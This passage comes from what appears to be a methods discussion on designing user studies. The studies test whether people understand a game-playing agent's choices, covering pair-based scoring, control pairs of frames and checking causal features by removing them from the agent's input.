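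Participants' scores depend on whether single frames or whole pairs are counted. With two possible actions, a participant who can't tell the frames in a pair apart will give the same answer for both and get exactly one right, scoring 50% on single frames but zero on whole pairs. A participant who knows only that the actions differ, and guesses their order, will get about half of the pairs right. Participants would have to get more than half of the pairs right to show that they know which action belongs to which frame.

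The test should also include pairs of frames that look different, such as one with a pipe and one with a hole. Some of these pairs should require the same action from the agent and others different actions, so that a viewer who always answers "the same" will get some wrong.

Viewers could predict the agent's actions perfectly and still rely on a different feature than the agent does. To test this, researchers could ask participants which detail caused the action, then change it in the agent's input. If a viewer correctly says that Mario jumps because of the pipe, the agent should stop jumping when the pipe is removed.
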